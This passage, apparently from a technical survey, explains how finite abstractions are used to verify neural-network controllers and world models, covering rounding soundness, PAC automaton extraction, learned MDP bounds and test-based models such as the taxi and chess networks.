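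In the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues had so far analysed only three of the undecided cells. They estimate that finishing the grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. They also replaced the original perception network, which uses attention, with a simpler convolutional one, because current tools bound attention poorly. In a trial with 10 GPU-hours for each network, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. Like the slower controller, the convolutional network was easier to verify but performed worse, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres against 0.17 for the attention network.

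The complete result depends on the less realistic images. Akinwande and colleagues compared each generator with 2,487 simulated camera frames held out of their own training data. On structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the grayscale GAN scored 0.449 and the colour world model 0.823. The root-mean-square pixel error, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, was 0.186 for the GAN and 0.118 for the world model. Part of the GAN's poor score may come from a difference in scenery, since Cai and colleagues trained it on their own unpublished images. Akinwande and colleagues also trained a grayscale world model, which scored 0.713 on structural similarity, but they report no safety proofs for it.

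The GAN roughly matches the scene's average brightness but loses most of the structure. The 6,536 proofs therefore apply to a car whose controller sees blurry approximations of the road. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates those approximations to real camera images.

They learned only the camera. The car's motion comes from two short equations:

next distance = distance − 0.05 × speed

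next speed = speed − 0.05 × (2.53 + 5.40u)

The equations leave out disturbances, the tyres and the road. They predict that a car at 20 metres per second can stop in about 25 metres. If the real car slowed 20% less sharply, it would need about 32 metres, and it could crash from some of the cells proved safe. A network that predicted the motion would have to learn these effects, and its errors would add to the camera's.

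### The region and the latent variables

A sound abstraction covers everything the network can do from the states and inputs the engineer chose to include. The states have to come from a bounded region because a finite grid can't cover an unbounded space. This is usually harmless if the abstraction treats leaving the region as a failure. Adams and colleagues do this with a single outside state, which the system can enter but never leave. The checker may then underestimate the safety of a policy that drives a car off the map and back, but it won't report a policy as safe merely because the car left the map.

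The latent variables are a bigger problem because their range determines which images the proof covers. Katz and colleagues trained their generator with latent values from −1 to 1. From their first verification results, they noticed that values near the ends of this range often produced visibly flawed images, so they reduced the range to −0.8 to 0.8 and ran the verification again. This was reasonable because a real camera would not produce those flaws, and the generator still approximated the training images about as well as before. But the smaller range made the property easier to prove, and no theorem shows that it covers every image the aircraft's camera could take.

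The range is also hard to interpret. The grayscale GAN in the braking problem has four latent variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01, with no direct physical meaning, so a reader can't tell whether the proof covers dusk. Akinwande and colleagues designed their colour world model to avoid this. Its only latent variable is the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so the proof covers a stated range of lighting. The proof also allows the sun to jump to a new altitude at every step. This can't happen in reality, but allowing it only makes the property harder to prove. The model leaves out rain and fog, and all its training images come from one simulated town.

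### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks treat every number as exact, but computers round. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which varies with hardware and software.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can invalidate a proof. They found inputs on which a network broke a property that a verifier had reported as proved. Many verifiers now account for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this only ensures correct bounds on what the network would output in exact arithmetic. The deployed network runs in rounded arithmetic, often with no fixed order of operations. They built networks that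 behave well in exact arithmetic and badly on some machines, and every verifier they tested missed the bad behaviour in at least some of these networks.

Those networks were deliberately designed to cause this problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether ordinary training also causes it, using three image classifiers and a certifier that makes no rounding errors. A certificate states that every image within a given distance of the original gets the same label as the original. For ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and found none at the distances used in practice, which were 0.141 to 0.3 for these networks. When Murray deliberately changed the weights in ways that had almost no effect in exact arithmetic, up to 7.9% of the certificates for ordinary test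 images were false.

Murray's remedy resembles the widening in the toy example. It bounds how far rounding could move the network's outputs for any input within the given distance, and issues a certificate only if the margin is large enough to cover this movement too. The check takes milliseconds per image. Most of the networks lost few certificates, but the one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, lost more.

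An engineer could instead analyse the program that runs the network, including its rounding, but this is much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight general software verifiers performed on 912 such tasks. In the simplest configuration, CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 false alarms, while ESBMC made no errors but gave answers on only 162 tasks.

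A tiny rounding error can make a control loop unsafe even if the network is otherwise perfect. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can only move towards a wall or stand still. At each step, it may choose any speed that would not take it past the wall before its next decision. In exact arithmetic, this rule keeps the robot safe forever. But if the robot is touching the wall and rounding turns a speed of zero into a very small positive one, the robot drives into it. Stopping earlier doesn't solve the problem, because similar errors could push the robot forward at every later step.

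A robot that can also reverse can correct for such errors. Teuber and colleagues first prove that the controller stays safe even if its speed is off by up to a fixed amount, then generate code whose rounding error is guaranteed to be smaller than that amount. In the robot example, they proved safety for errors of up to 0.25, so the program needed numbers of at most 17 bits instead of 32 and ran in less than half the time. To apply the same method to a cruise-control network, they first had to revise the existing safety rule, which depended on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. With the revised rule, they proved the network safe for an unlimited time, assuming that the equations for the cars' motion are correct.

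The model checker's arithmetic can introduce errors too. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that computes probability bounds for Markov decision processes, and proves it correct down to the rounding of each operation. The program runs about as fast as the leading tools.

The braking proofs don't have this protection. Akinwande and colleagues calculate their bounds in single precision and don't claim that the bounds are sound against rounding errors in their software, though they record where single and double precision disagree. Murray's results for ordinary networks suggest that rounding would change few of the 6,536 verdicts, if any, although Murray's classifiers process each image only once and the braking controller can run 238 times in a row. The error in the images is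 a much greater concern. The grayscale GAN's pixels are typically off by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, while rounding a number to single precision normally changes it by at most six parts in a hundred million.

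## Abstractions that are probably close to the system

Sound abstractions require equations or network weights, and often a lot of computing. Sampling requires much less. An engineer runs the system on random inputs, fits a finite model to the results, and uses statistics to bound the model's error.

An abstraction is probably approximately correct (PAC) if its error is at most ε with confidence at least 1 − δ. "Approximately" refers to ε, the error that the engineer tolerates, and "probably" refers to 1 − δ, the confidence that the random data was not misleading about that error.

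Suppose ε is 1%, δ is 5%, and the error is the share of inputs on which the abstraction and the system disagree. If many engineers repeated the procedure with fresh data, no more than about 5% would accept an abstraction that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs. The 1% is not an accident rate, because the inputs on which the two disagree might all be harmless, or they might include every input that leads to a crash.

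### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence of symbols (a "word" made of "letters") one symbol at a time and updates an internal list of numbers after each. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that accept or reject the whole sequence at the end. Such a network could accept the sequences of events that can happen in some environment and reject the others. A natural abstraction of it is a finite automaton, which also reads one symbol at a time but has only finitely many states.

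The extraction uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on a particular word to see whether the network accepts it. An equivalence query checks whether a candidate automaton agrees with the network on every word. If it doesn't, the query must return a word on which they differ, which L* uses to correct the candidate.

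Nobody can answer an equivalence query by running the network, because there are infinitely many words. Angluin's PAC version of the algorithm replaces it with a random test: draw some words, run both the automaton and the network on them, and accept the automaton if they agree every time. If the two disagree on a fraction ε of words or more, the chance that m independent words all miss the disagreement is at most (1 − ε)^m. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the following number of words for a test that comes after n earlier ones:

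m = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + (n + 1) × ln 2)

With an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the first test needs 100 × (3.00 + 0.69), or 369 words. If L* ran only one test, 300 words would be enough, but it may run many, and each could accept a bad automaton by chance. The formula limits that chance to 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth test needs 993 words.

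Under this formula, increasing accuracy requires many more test words than increasing confidence does. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% increases the first test from 369 words to 991. Reducing the tolerated error from 1% to 0.01%, with confidence kept at 95%, increases it from 369 words to 36,889.

The meaning of the 1% tolerance depends on how the program draws its words. Before each letter, the program either stops, with a fixed probability, or adds a letter, with every letter equally likely by default. If it stops with probability 0.1, the average word has nine letters, and only about 0.5% of words have 50 or more. An automaton could be wrong about all of these long words and still be within the 1% tolerance. There is a 15% chance that none of the 369 words is that long.

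Rare inputs are just as easy to miss. With an alphabet of five letters, about 3 words in 100,000 begin with any given sequence of six letters. If the network wrongly accepted every word with that beginning, the first test would have roughly a one in 80 chance of including such a word. The environment may also produce words at different rates, so a sequence that is rare when the program picks letters at random could be part of a robot's daily routine.

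There may also be no correct automaton to find, because some recurrent networks can accept sets of words that no finite automaton describes exactly, such as all strings of correctly nested brackets. L* might then keep correcting its candidate forever. Mayr and Yovine dealt with this in earlier work by capping the number of states and the length of the words.

### Testing each counterexample on the network

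Khmelnitsky and colleagues propose property-directed verification, which checks the property while the automaton is still being extracted. They point out that if model checking starts only after extraction is finished, a verdict of "satisfied" is only as good as the approximation, and a counterexample may be spurious.

The property is an automaton that accepts every permitted word, and the network violates it by accepting a forbidden word. Whenever L* proposes a candidate, the checker looks for a forbidden word that the candidate accepts. If it finds one, the program runs the network on that word. If the network also accepts it, the violation is genuine and the search ends. If the network rejects it, the counterexample is spurious, and L* uses the word to correct the candidate. The refinement loop of Clarke and colleagues works in the same way, but here a single run of the network is enough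 to determine whether a counterexample is genuine.

When the candidate accepts no forbidden words, the program draws random words and looks for any that the network accepts and the candidate rejects. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds. Any forbidden word that the network accepts must be one of these, because the candidate rejects all forbidden words. The test therefore shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that such violations have total probability below ε. Words that only the candidate accepts don't weaken this guarantee, as with any covering model.

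A reported violation is therefore certain, whereas a report of "satisfied" is only probably approximately correct.

To compare the methods, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states each, trained a network to imitate each one, and checked the networks against 138 properties in total. They set both ε and δ to 0.0005 and stopped each run after ten minutes.

| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of counterexample | Average number of membership queries |
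|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling only | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract first, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting first was slow because L* kept refining details that were irrelevant to the property. Its final automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method.

The property-directed method missed at least 13 violations that random sampling found. Its average time was 21 seconds, so at most four runs can have reached the ten-minute limit. In at least nine of these cases, then, it apparently reported "satisfied" for a network that violates the property. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows violations with a total probability below 0.0005, but it shows that this allowance matters in practice.

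The short counterexamples are also more informative. One network wrongly accepted the word a, b, c, e, e. In the extracted automaton, the letters a, b, c, e form a loop, so the researchers tried repeating them. The network wrongly accepted every version they tried, up to 100 repetitions. They found similar families of errors for 81 of the 109 violations. A loop in the automaton can help researchers find errors on very long words, which random tests rarely reach.

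They also trained seven networks on recorded contacts between people in places such as a hospital and a school. Each network had to recognise possible chains of contact, in which every person meets the next and the meetings happen in order. The networks were about 99% accurate on test data. The property required each pair of neighbours in an accepted chain to have met at some point in the records. All seven networks violated it. For each network, the property-directed method found a violating chain of only two people, taking 0.4 seconds on average. The chains in the training and test data had between 5 and 15 people, so the accuracy figure did not cover chains of two.

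### A finite model learned from the environment

A PAC automaton describes only the network, so it doesn't establish the second step, from the network to the environment. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, sample the environment itself, so their theorem links the finite model to the environment directly. Their experiments use simulators of five standard control tasks as the environment, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole).

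They start with a policy already trained by reinforcement learning and record what happens when it acts. They use this data to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code from which it can roughly reconstruct the original. Here the code is a string of bits, so there are finitely many codes, and each one is a state of the finite model. A second network predicts the probability of each next code. A third network, a simplified copy of the original policy called the distilled policy, chooses an action from the current code.

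The CartPole model has nine bits, which makes 512 states. Three bits copy the labels from the real state, so the finite model never gets a label wrong. These labels mark an unsafe position, an unsafe angle, and the reset at the end of an episode. The other six bits provide 64 codes to distinguish between all the positions, speeds and angles that share the same labels.

Delgrange and colleagues' 2021 method trained the model on a substitute for the errors they wanted to reduce, and it needed special measures to stop the model from giving every state the same code. The model also predicted each bit independently, which can make it very inaccurate. In one example from Delgrange and colleagues, the system moves to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise to one of two unsafe states. The best model with independent bits gives the goal state a probability of only 3/16. It gives another 3/16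 to staying in place, which never happens, and a quarter to states labeled both "goal" and "unsafe". The newer model predicts each bit based on the earlier ones. Its training directly reduces the errors that appear in the theorem, and it learns up to ten times faster.

Those errors are called local losses. Their definition uses ξ(s), the share of time the system spends in state s when the distilled policy runs in the environment for a very long time.

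- The reward loss, L_R, is the average difference between the reward the environment gives and the reward the finite model predicts.
- The transition loss, L_P, is the average distance between the environment's probabilities for the next code and the model's probabilities.

Both averages are taken over the states and actions that occur while the policy runs. The second average uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If any two different codes count as one unit apart, this equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of codes. The transition loss then lies between 0 and 1. For example, if the environment moves to code A with probability 0.7 and to code B with probability 0.3, while the model gives each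 of them 0.5, the distance is 0.2.

### An average bound and a bound for single states

Exact probabilistic bisimulation is too strict a requirement for a learned model, so the theorems use a bisimulation distance, which measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. It is the largest difference between the two states' values for any property in a large family. The properties are discounted, so an event t steps in the future is weighted by γ^t, where γ is below 1. The distance is 0 if the states are bisimilar and is at most 1.

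The first theorem concerns the distance between a real state and its own code, averaged over the states that the policy visits:

average distance ≤ (L_R + γ × L_P) / (1 − γ)

The second concerns two real states, s₁ and s₂, that have the same code:

distance ≤ (L_R + γ × L_P) / (1 − γ) × (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂))

The theorems assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. It must also be ergodic, which roughly means that under any policy it keeps returning to the same set of states wherever it starts. Tasks that run in episodes and then reset satisfy this. Rewards must lie between −1/2 and 1/2, which can be arranged by rescaling them, and codes must preserve labels, which the construction ensures. The agent must also follow the distilled policy, and a verdict for that policy may not hold for the original one.

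A safety property depends on labels, not rewards, and for this case Delgrange and colleagues had proved a simpler bound in 2021. Take the discounted probability of reaching some labelled set of states, such as the unsafe ones. The environment's figure and the finite model's differ, on average over the states visited, by at most

γ × L_P / (1 − γ)

The proof is short enough to sketch. Call the average difference D. In one step, the model misplaces L_P of its probability on average, and each unit of misplaced probability can change the result by at most 1. From wherever the real system lands, the remaining difference is again D on average, because the average already covers the long run. Both contributions lie one step ahead, so both get a factor of γ. This gives D ≤ γ × L_P + γ × D, and solving for D gives the bound. (It is a relative of the simulation lemma, the standard result on how one-step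 errors accumulate.)

Even large errors in rarely visited states have little effect on the average. A value of 0.01 might mean that every state is off by 0.01. It could also mean that the system spends 1% of its time in states from which it is certain to crash soon, but which are perfectly safe according to the finite model. Delgrange's warehouse robot, with its seldom-used shortcut, would have this problem.

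The second theorem covers single states by dividing the average bound by how often they occur. If a state takes up a share ξ(s) of the time, its distance from its code can't be more than the average divided by ξ(s), because otherwise that state alone would push the average too high. This makes the bound much weaker for rare states. With a transition loss of 0.0001, no reward loss and a discount of 0.99, the average bound is just under 0.01, which would be very good. For two states that each take up 1% of the time, the second bound is 200 times as large, or nearly 2, although the distance can't exceed 1.

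A good policy seldom goes near dangerous states, so the second bound is weakest for the states that matter most to safety. If the state consists of real numbers, the system normally never returns to exactly the same state. The probability ξ(s) is then zero for nearly every state, so the bound is infinite. It is useful only for states the system keeps returning to, such as the reset between episodes.

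### The figures for CartPole

Nobody knows the environment's exact probabilities, so the transition loss has to be estimated from a run. At each step, a program looks up the probability that the finite model gave to the code that came next and subtracts it from 1. The average of these numbers is the estimate. This method takes more data than the 369-word test because it must measure the size of a nonzero loss, whereas the test only had to detect any disagreement. Delgrange and colleagues show that ln(4/δ) / (2ε²) steps are enough to estimate both losses to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. They used an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 99.5%, for which 33,424 steps are enough.

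The proof assumes that the steps are independent draws. Successive positions of a cart are strongly correlated, so 33,424 of them in a row contain less information than the same number of independent ones. The true confidence may therefore be lower than stated, unless someone spaces out the samples or uses a bound designed for correlated data.

For CartPole, Delgrange and colleagues report a transition loss of 0.3996 at a discount of 0.99. The reachability bound is then 0.99 × 0.3996 / 0.01, or 39.6. The version that includes rewards adds their reward loss of 0.0050 and comes to 40.1. Neither the difference between two probabilities nor the bisimulation distance can be more than 1, so the theorem is correct here but rules nothing out. The same is true of the other four tasks. The bounds in this table follow from the losses they report:

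| Task | States in the finite model | Transition loss | Bound on the average error in reachability | Discounted failure probability in the finite model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

At this discount, the bound drops below 1 only if the transition loss is below about 0.0101. CartPole's loss is 40 times that, and even LunarLander's is 13 times that. Collecting more data would make the estimate of the loss more precise but would not reduce the loss itself. A lower discount would lower the bound, but for CartPole it would have to be below about 0.71, and an event ten steps away would then count for only 3% of its full weight.

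The estimate can exaggerate the loss when the environment is random. If a fair coin decides the next code and the model predicts 50–50, the true loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.5 because the model gave only half its probability to whichever code came up. Delgrange and colleagues note that the true loss will often be lower than the estimate for this reason. But randomness doesn't inflate the estimate for CartPole, because its simulated physics is deterministic apart from the random starting positions, and the estimate equals the true loss when only one next code is possible.

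The failure probabilities in the last column are discounted, so a failure 150 steps into an episode counts for only 0.22 of a failure. If all of CartPole's failures happened at that point, a figure of 0.032 would mean that about 14% of episodes fail. These probabilities are for the finite model, and the theorem allows the simulator's figure to be anything from 0 to 1.

### Why the policies do well anyway

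When Delgrange and colleagues ran the distilled policies in the original simulators, the policies nevertheless earned about as much reward as the ones they were copied from, and sometimes more. The researchers also compared the discounted reward that the finite model predicts from the starting state with the reward they measured. On a scale from −50 to 50, the gap was 3.7 for CartPole and 0.04 for LunarLander.

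A model can have a large transition loss and still make good predictions. For example, a vehicle might take exactly five steps to cross each cell of a grid. The finite model doesn't record where in the cell the vehicle is, so at each step it gives a probability of 0.8 to staying and 0.2 to moving on. This gets the average speed exactly right. But on the four steps when the vehicle stays, the model puts 0.2 of its probability on the wrong outcome, and on the fifth, when the vehicle moves on, it puts 0.8 there. The transition loss is the average over the five steps, 0.32, and at a discount of 0.99 the bound is about 32.

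If the goal is ten cells away, the real vehicle reaches it after 50 steps, which has a discounted value of 0.605. The finite model's value is 0.611, so the actual error is about 0.006, roughly 5,000 times smaller than the bound.

The bound is so loose because it treats all misplaced probability as if it turned certain success into certain failure. In this example, the model's errors only put a vehicle a little ahead of schedule or a little behind. But a model that overlooked a 32% chance of crashing at every step would have about the same transition loss, and for that model the pessimism would be justified. A better theorem would have to take into account which mistakes the model makes, as well as how many.

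Good rewards don't fill this gap. Each reported return is an average over 30 episodes, and even 30 episodes without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10%. Rewards also measure how well the policy performs, not whether the finite model correctly predicts the policy's failures. The difference between predicted and measured reward is more relevant to a safety argument, but it comes from testing and covers only the usual starting states.

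### Policies composed room by room

In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) apply the method to larger tasks by dividing them up. Their environment is a map of rooms. For each room and each exit, they train a policy that tries to reach that exit without entering a bad state. A planner then chooses which exit to aim for in each room. Their training procedure learns the finite model and the policy together, so there is no separate policy to distil afterwards.

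The planner needs to know how likely each policy is to succeed from the point where the agent enters the room, and an average over all visited states doesn't tell it that. Delgrange and colleagues therefore prove a bound for the start of an episode. Each episode passes through the reset state, so the share of time spent there is one divided by the average episode length. Dividing the average bound by this share, as in the theorem for single states, gives

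difference in value at the start ≤ L_P × (average episode length) / (1 − γ)

This bound is more useful than the average one, but it is larger. With CartPole's transition loss and episodes of 100 steps, it would be about 4,000. Dividing the task into rooms helps by shortening the episodes. If an agent needs 20 steps to leave a room and the discount is 0.99, the planner's figure for that room is reliable to within 0.05 provided the transition loss is at most 0.000025, which is about 1/5,000 of the best loss in the earlier experiments.

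The number of samples also increases. Their theorem requires about six million steps to estimate the average bound to within 0.05 with 95% confidence at this discount. The sample size for the bound at the start of an episode can't be calculated in advance, because the program samples until it satisfies a stopping rule that depends on the current estimates of the loss and the episode length. It also needs a guaranteed minimum for how often the environment resets, which the simulator's time limit can provide.

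Given the figures for the rooms, the planning problem is a small Markov decision process. Each state records the current room and the door the agent entered through, since the safest exit may depend on the entrance. If the agent leaves one room after i steps and the next after j steps, the product of the two discounts is γ^i × γ^j = γ^(i+j), which is the correct discount for the whole journey. The planner can therefore multiply the values of the rooms along a route as if they were probabilities.

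In a case study by Delgrange and colleagues, an agent had to cross a grid to a distant goal while avoiding moving obstacles. A standard deep reinforcement learning method never found a policy that reached the goal, even with extra rewards to guide it. The composed controller succeeded with high probability, and its observed values were close to those the planner had predicted from the finite models. This agreement is empirical evidence that the abstraction is faithful. The theorem would add a guarantee only where the measured loss is small enough to bring the bound below 1.

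## Abstractions supported only by tests

Many finite models have no theorem to support them, or only one as loose as the bound for CartPole. The only evidence for these models is that they agree with the system in tests, so they are at best empirically faithful.

Agreement shows that the abstraction was right on the cases tested. It also supports a conclusion about untested cases if three conditions hold: the engineer drew the test cases independently at random, finished the abstraction before looking at them, and will use it on cases from the same distribution. If the two then agree on all N test cases, the engineer can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most 3/N of cases from that distribution, or 0.15% for 2,000 tests. PAC guarantees rest on the same reasoning. In practice, engineers often keep correcting an abstraction until it passes its tests, which breaks the second condition.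 They then use it to choose actions, and those actions may lead to situations that were rare in the tests, which would break the third.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how a planner performs in a small chess-like game when its world model has passed its tests but lacks a rule. A language model wrote a program to simulate the game, and the planner used the program to choose its moves. The language model's instructions left out the rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. Each program had to reproduce a sample of random games without error. The missing rule decides only 2.5% of random games, so there is a 36% chance that it never comes up in 40 of them. Nine of 20 programs passed, all on samples in which the rule never came up. But the rule decides about half of all games between competent planners.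 Planners using the nine programs scored 35% against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with the 50% expected in an even match.

In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a faulty program agreed with the true game on all 8,156 checks and then lost every match. Replacing just one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

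### Two models that agree with each other

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) compares the automaton that L* proposes with a second finite model of the same recurrent network, instead of testing the automaton against the network on random words.

The program builds the second model from the list of numbers that the network updates after each letter. It divides the possible lists into regions, starting with only one, and treats each region as one state. To find where a region leads on a given letter, it follows a single list from that region. When the two models disagree about a word, the program runs the network on that word. If the automaton was wrong, L* corrects it. If the regions were too coarse, the program splits one of them. It stops when the two models agree.

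Every correction is based on a real run of the network, so the method never reports a false counterexample. But the two models can agree and both be wrong about the network, because this abstraction follows only one point in a region, while a sound one would have to account for every point. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement does not guarantee equivalence with the network. They ran 54 extractions on networks trained to recognise small, randomly generated languages. In 36 of them, the method recovered the intended language exactly. In another, it stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

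The method found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the extraction showed that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexamples in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues had made invalid examples by altering up to nine characters of valid addresses, which may be why the test set didn't reveal the problem.

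The automaton extracted from this network had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training data was close to chance, but the errors it helped find were real.

### The taxi network and its map

A model can also be highly accurate on single steps even when its predictions are inconsistent with one another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a board of seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into the columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. A model that always allows all seven columns encodes nothing about the board, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

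"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tests networks trained to predict the next turn of a taxi in Manhattan from its starting point, its destination and its turns so far. The correct model was a known map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly 100% of the networks' predicted turns were legal. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so a network should accept the same continuations after both. The best network, trained on random routes, did so for only about half of the states tested. A network trained on shortest routes did so for 10%.

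Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the best network's routes, and it included streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the network's map. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% when a random legal turn replaced 1% of its choices, and 8% when it replaced 10%. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

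Later work has revised part of that conclusion. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the network trained on random routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They could also edit that position, and for 94% of the intersections they were able to test, the edited network usually chose the correct turn for the new position.

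The network's problem was keeping track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their signals interfere. Rides in training began about 9 moves from the destination, but the test behind the drawn map used pairs of points typically 32 moves apart. When a long ride was still far from its destination, the signal for the current position weakened, and the network sometimes chose a turn that was legal only at another intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The original diagnosis fits the networks trained on shortest routes better, since they represented fewer than a fifth of the intersections reliably. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a different training objective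 also made such a network more consistent and better at handling detours.

An abstraction of the network has to include the network's errors as well as its internal map. The map alone is finite, readable and almost correct, but a checker could use it to prove that the taxi always stays on the streets, even though the network leaves them in 8.5% of these rides.

Chess networks show a similar gap between test scores and reliability. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks to predict moves. Those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on test games. The researchers then had each network play an opponent that always picked the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent succeeded against all 24 networks, though not in every game. Against one network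 trained on 16 million human games, it forced an illegal move in about 39% of games that started from familiar openings and 86% of games that started after 60 random legal moves.

Balogh and Jelasity could also decode the board position from the networks' activations, but in most of the networks the decoded position had little influence on the predicted moves. An abstraction built from those positions could therefore represent the board correctly but fail to predict what the network will do next.

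### Models judged by reward

In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023), Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues learn a finite model of an environment without using a neural world model. Simulators of four standard control tasks stand in for the environment. For each task, they record 2,500 episodes from a trained agent. They group similar states into clusters, and a learning algorithm turns the sequences of clusters and actions into a Markov decision process. If what happens after a cluster depends on how the agent reached it, the algorithm splits the cluster into several states.

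The model checker PRISM then finds the policy with the best chance of reaching the goal in this model. Tappler and colleagues run the policy in the simulator for 50 episodes, add the new data and relearn the model, for up to 25 rounds. Unlike the random games in the chess-like example, each round therefore tests the model in the situations its own policy reaches.

The models are small. For CartPole, 213 states were enough for a policy with an average reward of 195, the usual threshold for solving the task. For a simulated lunar lander, a model with about 1,100 states gave a policy that landed successfully 81% of the time. When it failed to land, it usually hovered near the landing site instead of crashing. These figures depend partly on human help. The researchers chose by hand how to simplify the lander's eight-number states before clustering. With an automatic method, the success rate fell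 to 35%.

As with the policies of Delgrange and colleagues, high rewards don't show that the model's probabilities are right. Suppose the model gives two actions success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, but the true figures are 0.5 and 0.2. The policy still picks the better action and gets as much reward as possible, but the claim that it succeeds with probability at least 0.9 is false.

The policy that runs in the simulator also differs from the one PRISM analysed. PRISM's analysis assumes the agent always knows which model state it is in. In the simulator this is often unclear, so the program keeps up to four candidate states, gives each a weight, and picks an action at random according to the weights.

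### Proofs from tested rules

The proofs in *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) are rigorous, but they start from rules that have only passed tests. A language model plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players start without knowing the rules or the goal. It works out the rules and writes them in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. The learned model is this set of explicit rules, so there is again no neural world model between the rules and the environment, which is the game itself.

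The agent tries actions and writes each hypothesis as a short program that compares it with recorded moves. If any recorded move contradicts a hypothesis, the agent must revise or withdraw it before playing on. Later it merges related hypotheses. In one game, buttons move coloured tiles in four different ways, and the agent replaced its eleven hypotheses about them with the single rule that every button only rearranges the tiles.

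So no button can change the number of tiles of each colour. If the level needs a yellow tile and someone recolours the only one, the level can't be won. The Lean proof of this covers every sequence of clicks, including those nobody has tried.

Across all 25 public games, the agent wrote 742 hypotheses, withdrew 143 and ended up with 283 rules, 220 of them in Lean. Lean replayed a winning run for each of the 183 levels, checking the parts of the state that the formal model represents. The agent scored 99.9 out of 100. Its winning runs took 7,448 actions, 43% of the human baseline, but it took 24,604 actions in total, including exploration and failed attempts.

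Pan and colleagues also tested the finished rules for three games on screens the agent had never seen. The rules accepted every valid move in two of the games and between 99.47% and 99.95% of valid moves in the third.

A missing move matters when the claim is that something is impossible. To study such claims, Pan and colleagues took two levels in which every action has a cost and set the budget one unit too low to win. The cheapest wins cost 19 and 36, and the budgets were 18 and 35. The agent did not know these minimum costs. Its proofs typically assign each state w a number V(w) that satisfies two conditions:

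V(w) ≤ cost of an action + V(next state), for every legal action

V(w) ≤ 0, if w is a winning state

Adding up the first condition along any winning run shows that the run uses at least the amount V assigns to the starting state. If that amount exceeds the budget, nobody can win.

The agent produced a complete proof of impossibility in all six runs, three for each level. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with coding tools but without this method, produced none in twelve runs. Four of the agent's six proofs also had the right minimum cost, apart from a harmless difference in whether the final move counts. The other two gave wrong values, 20 for the first level and 47 for the second.

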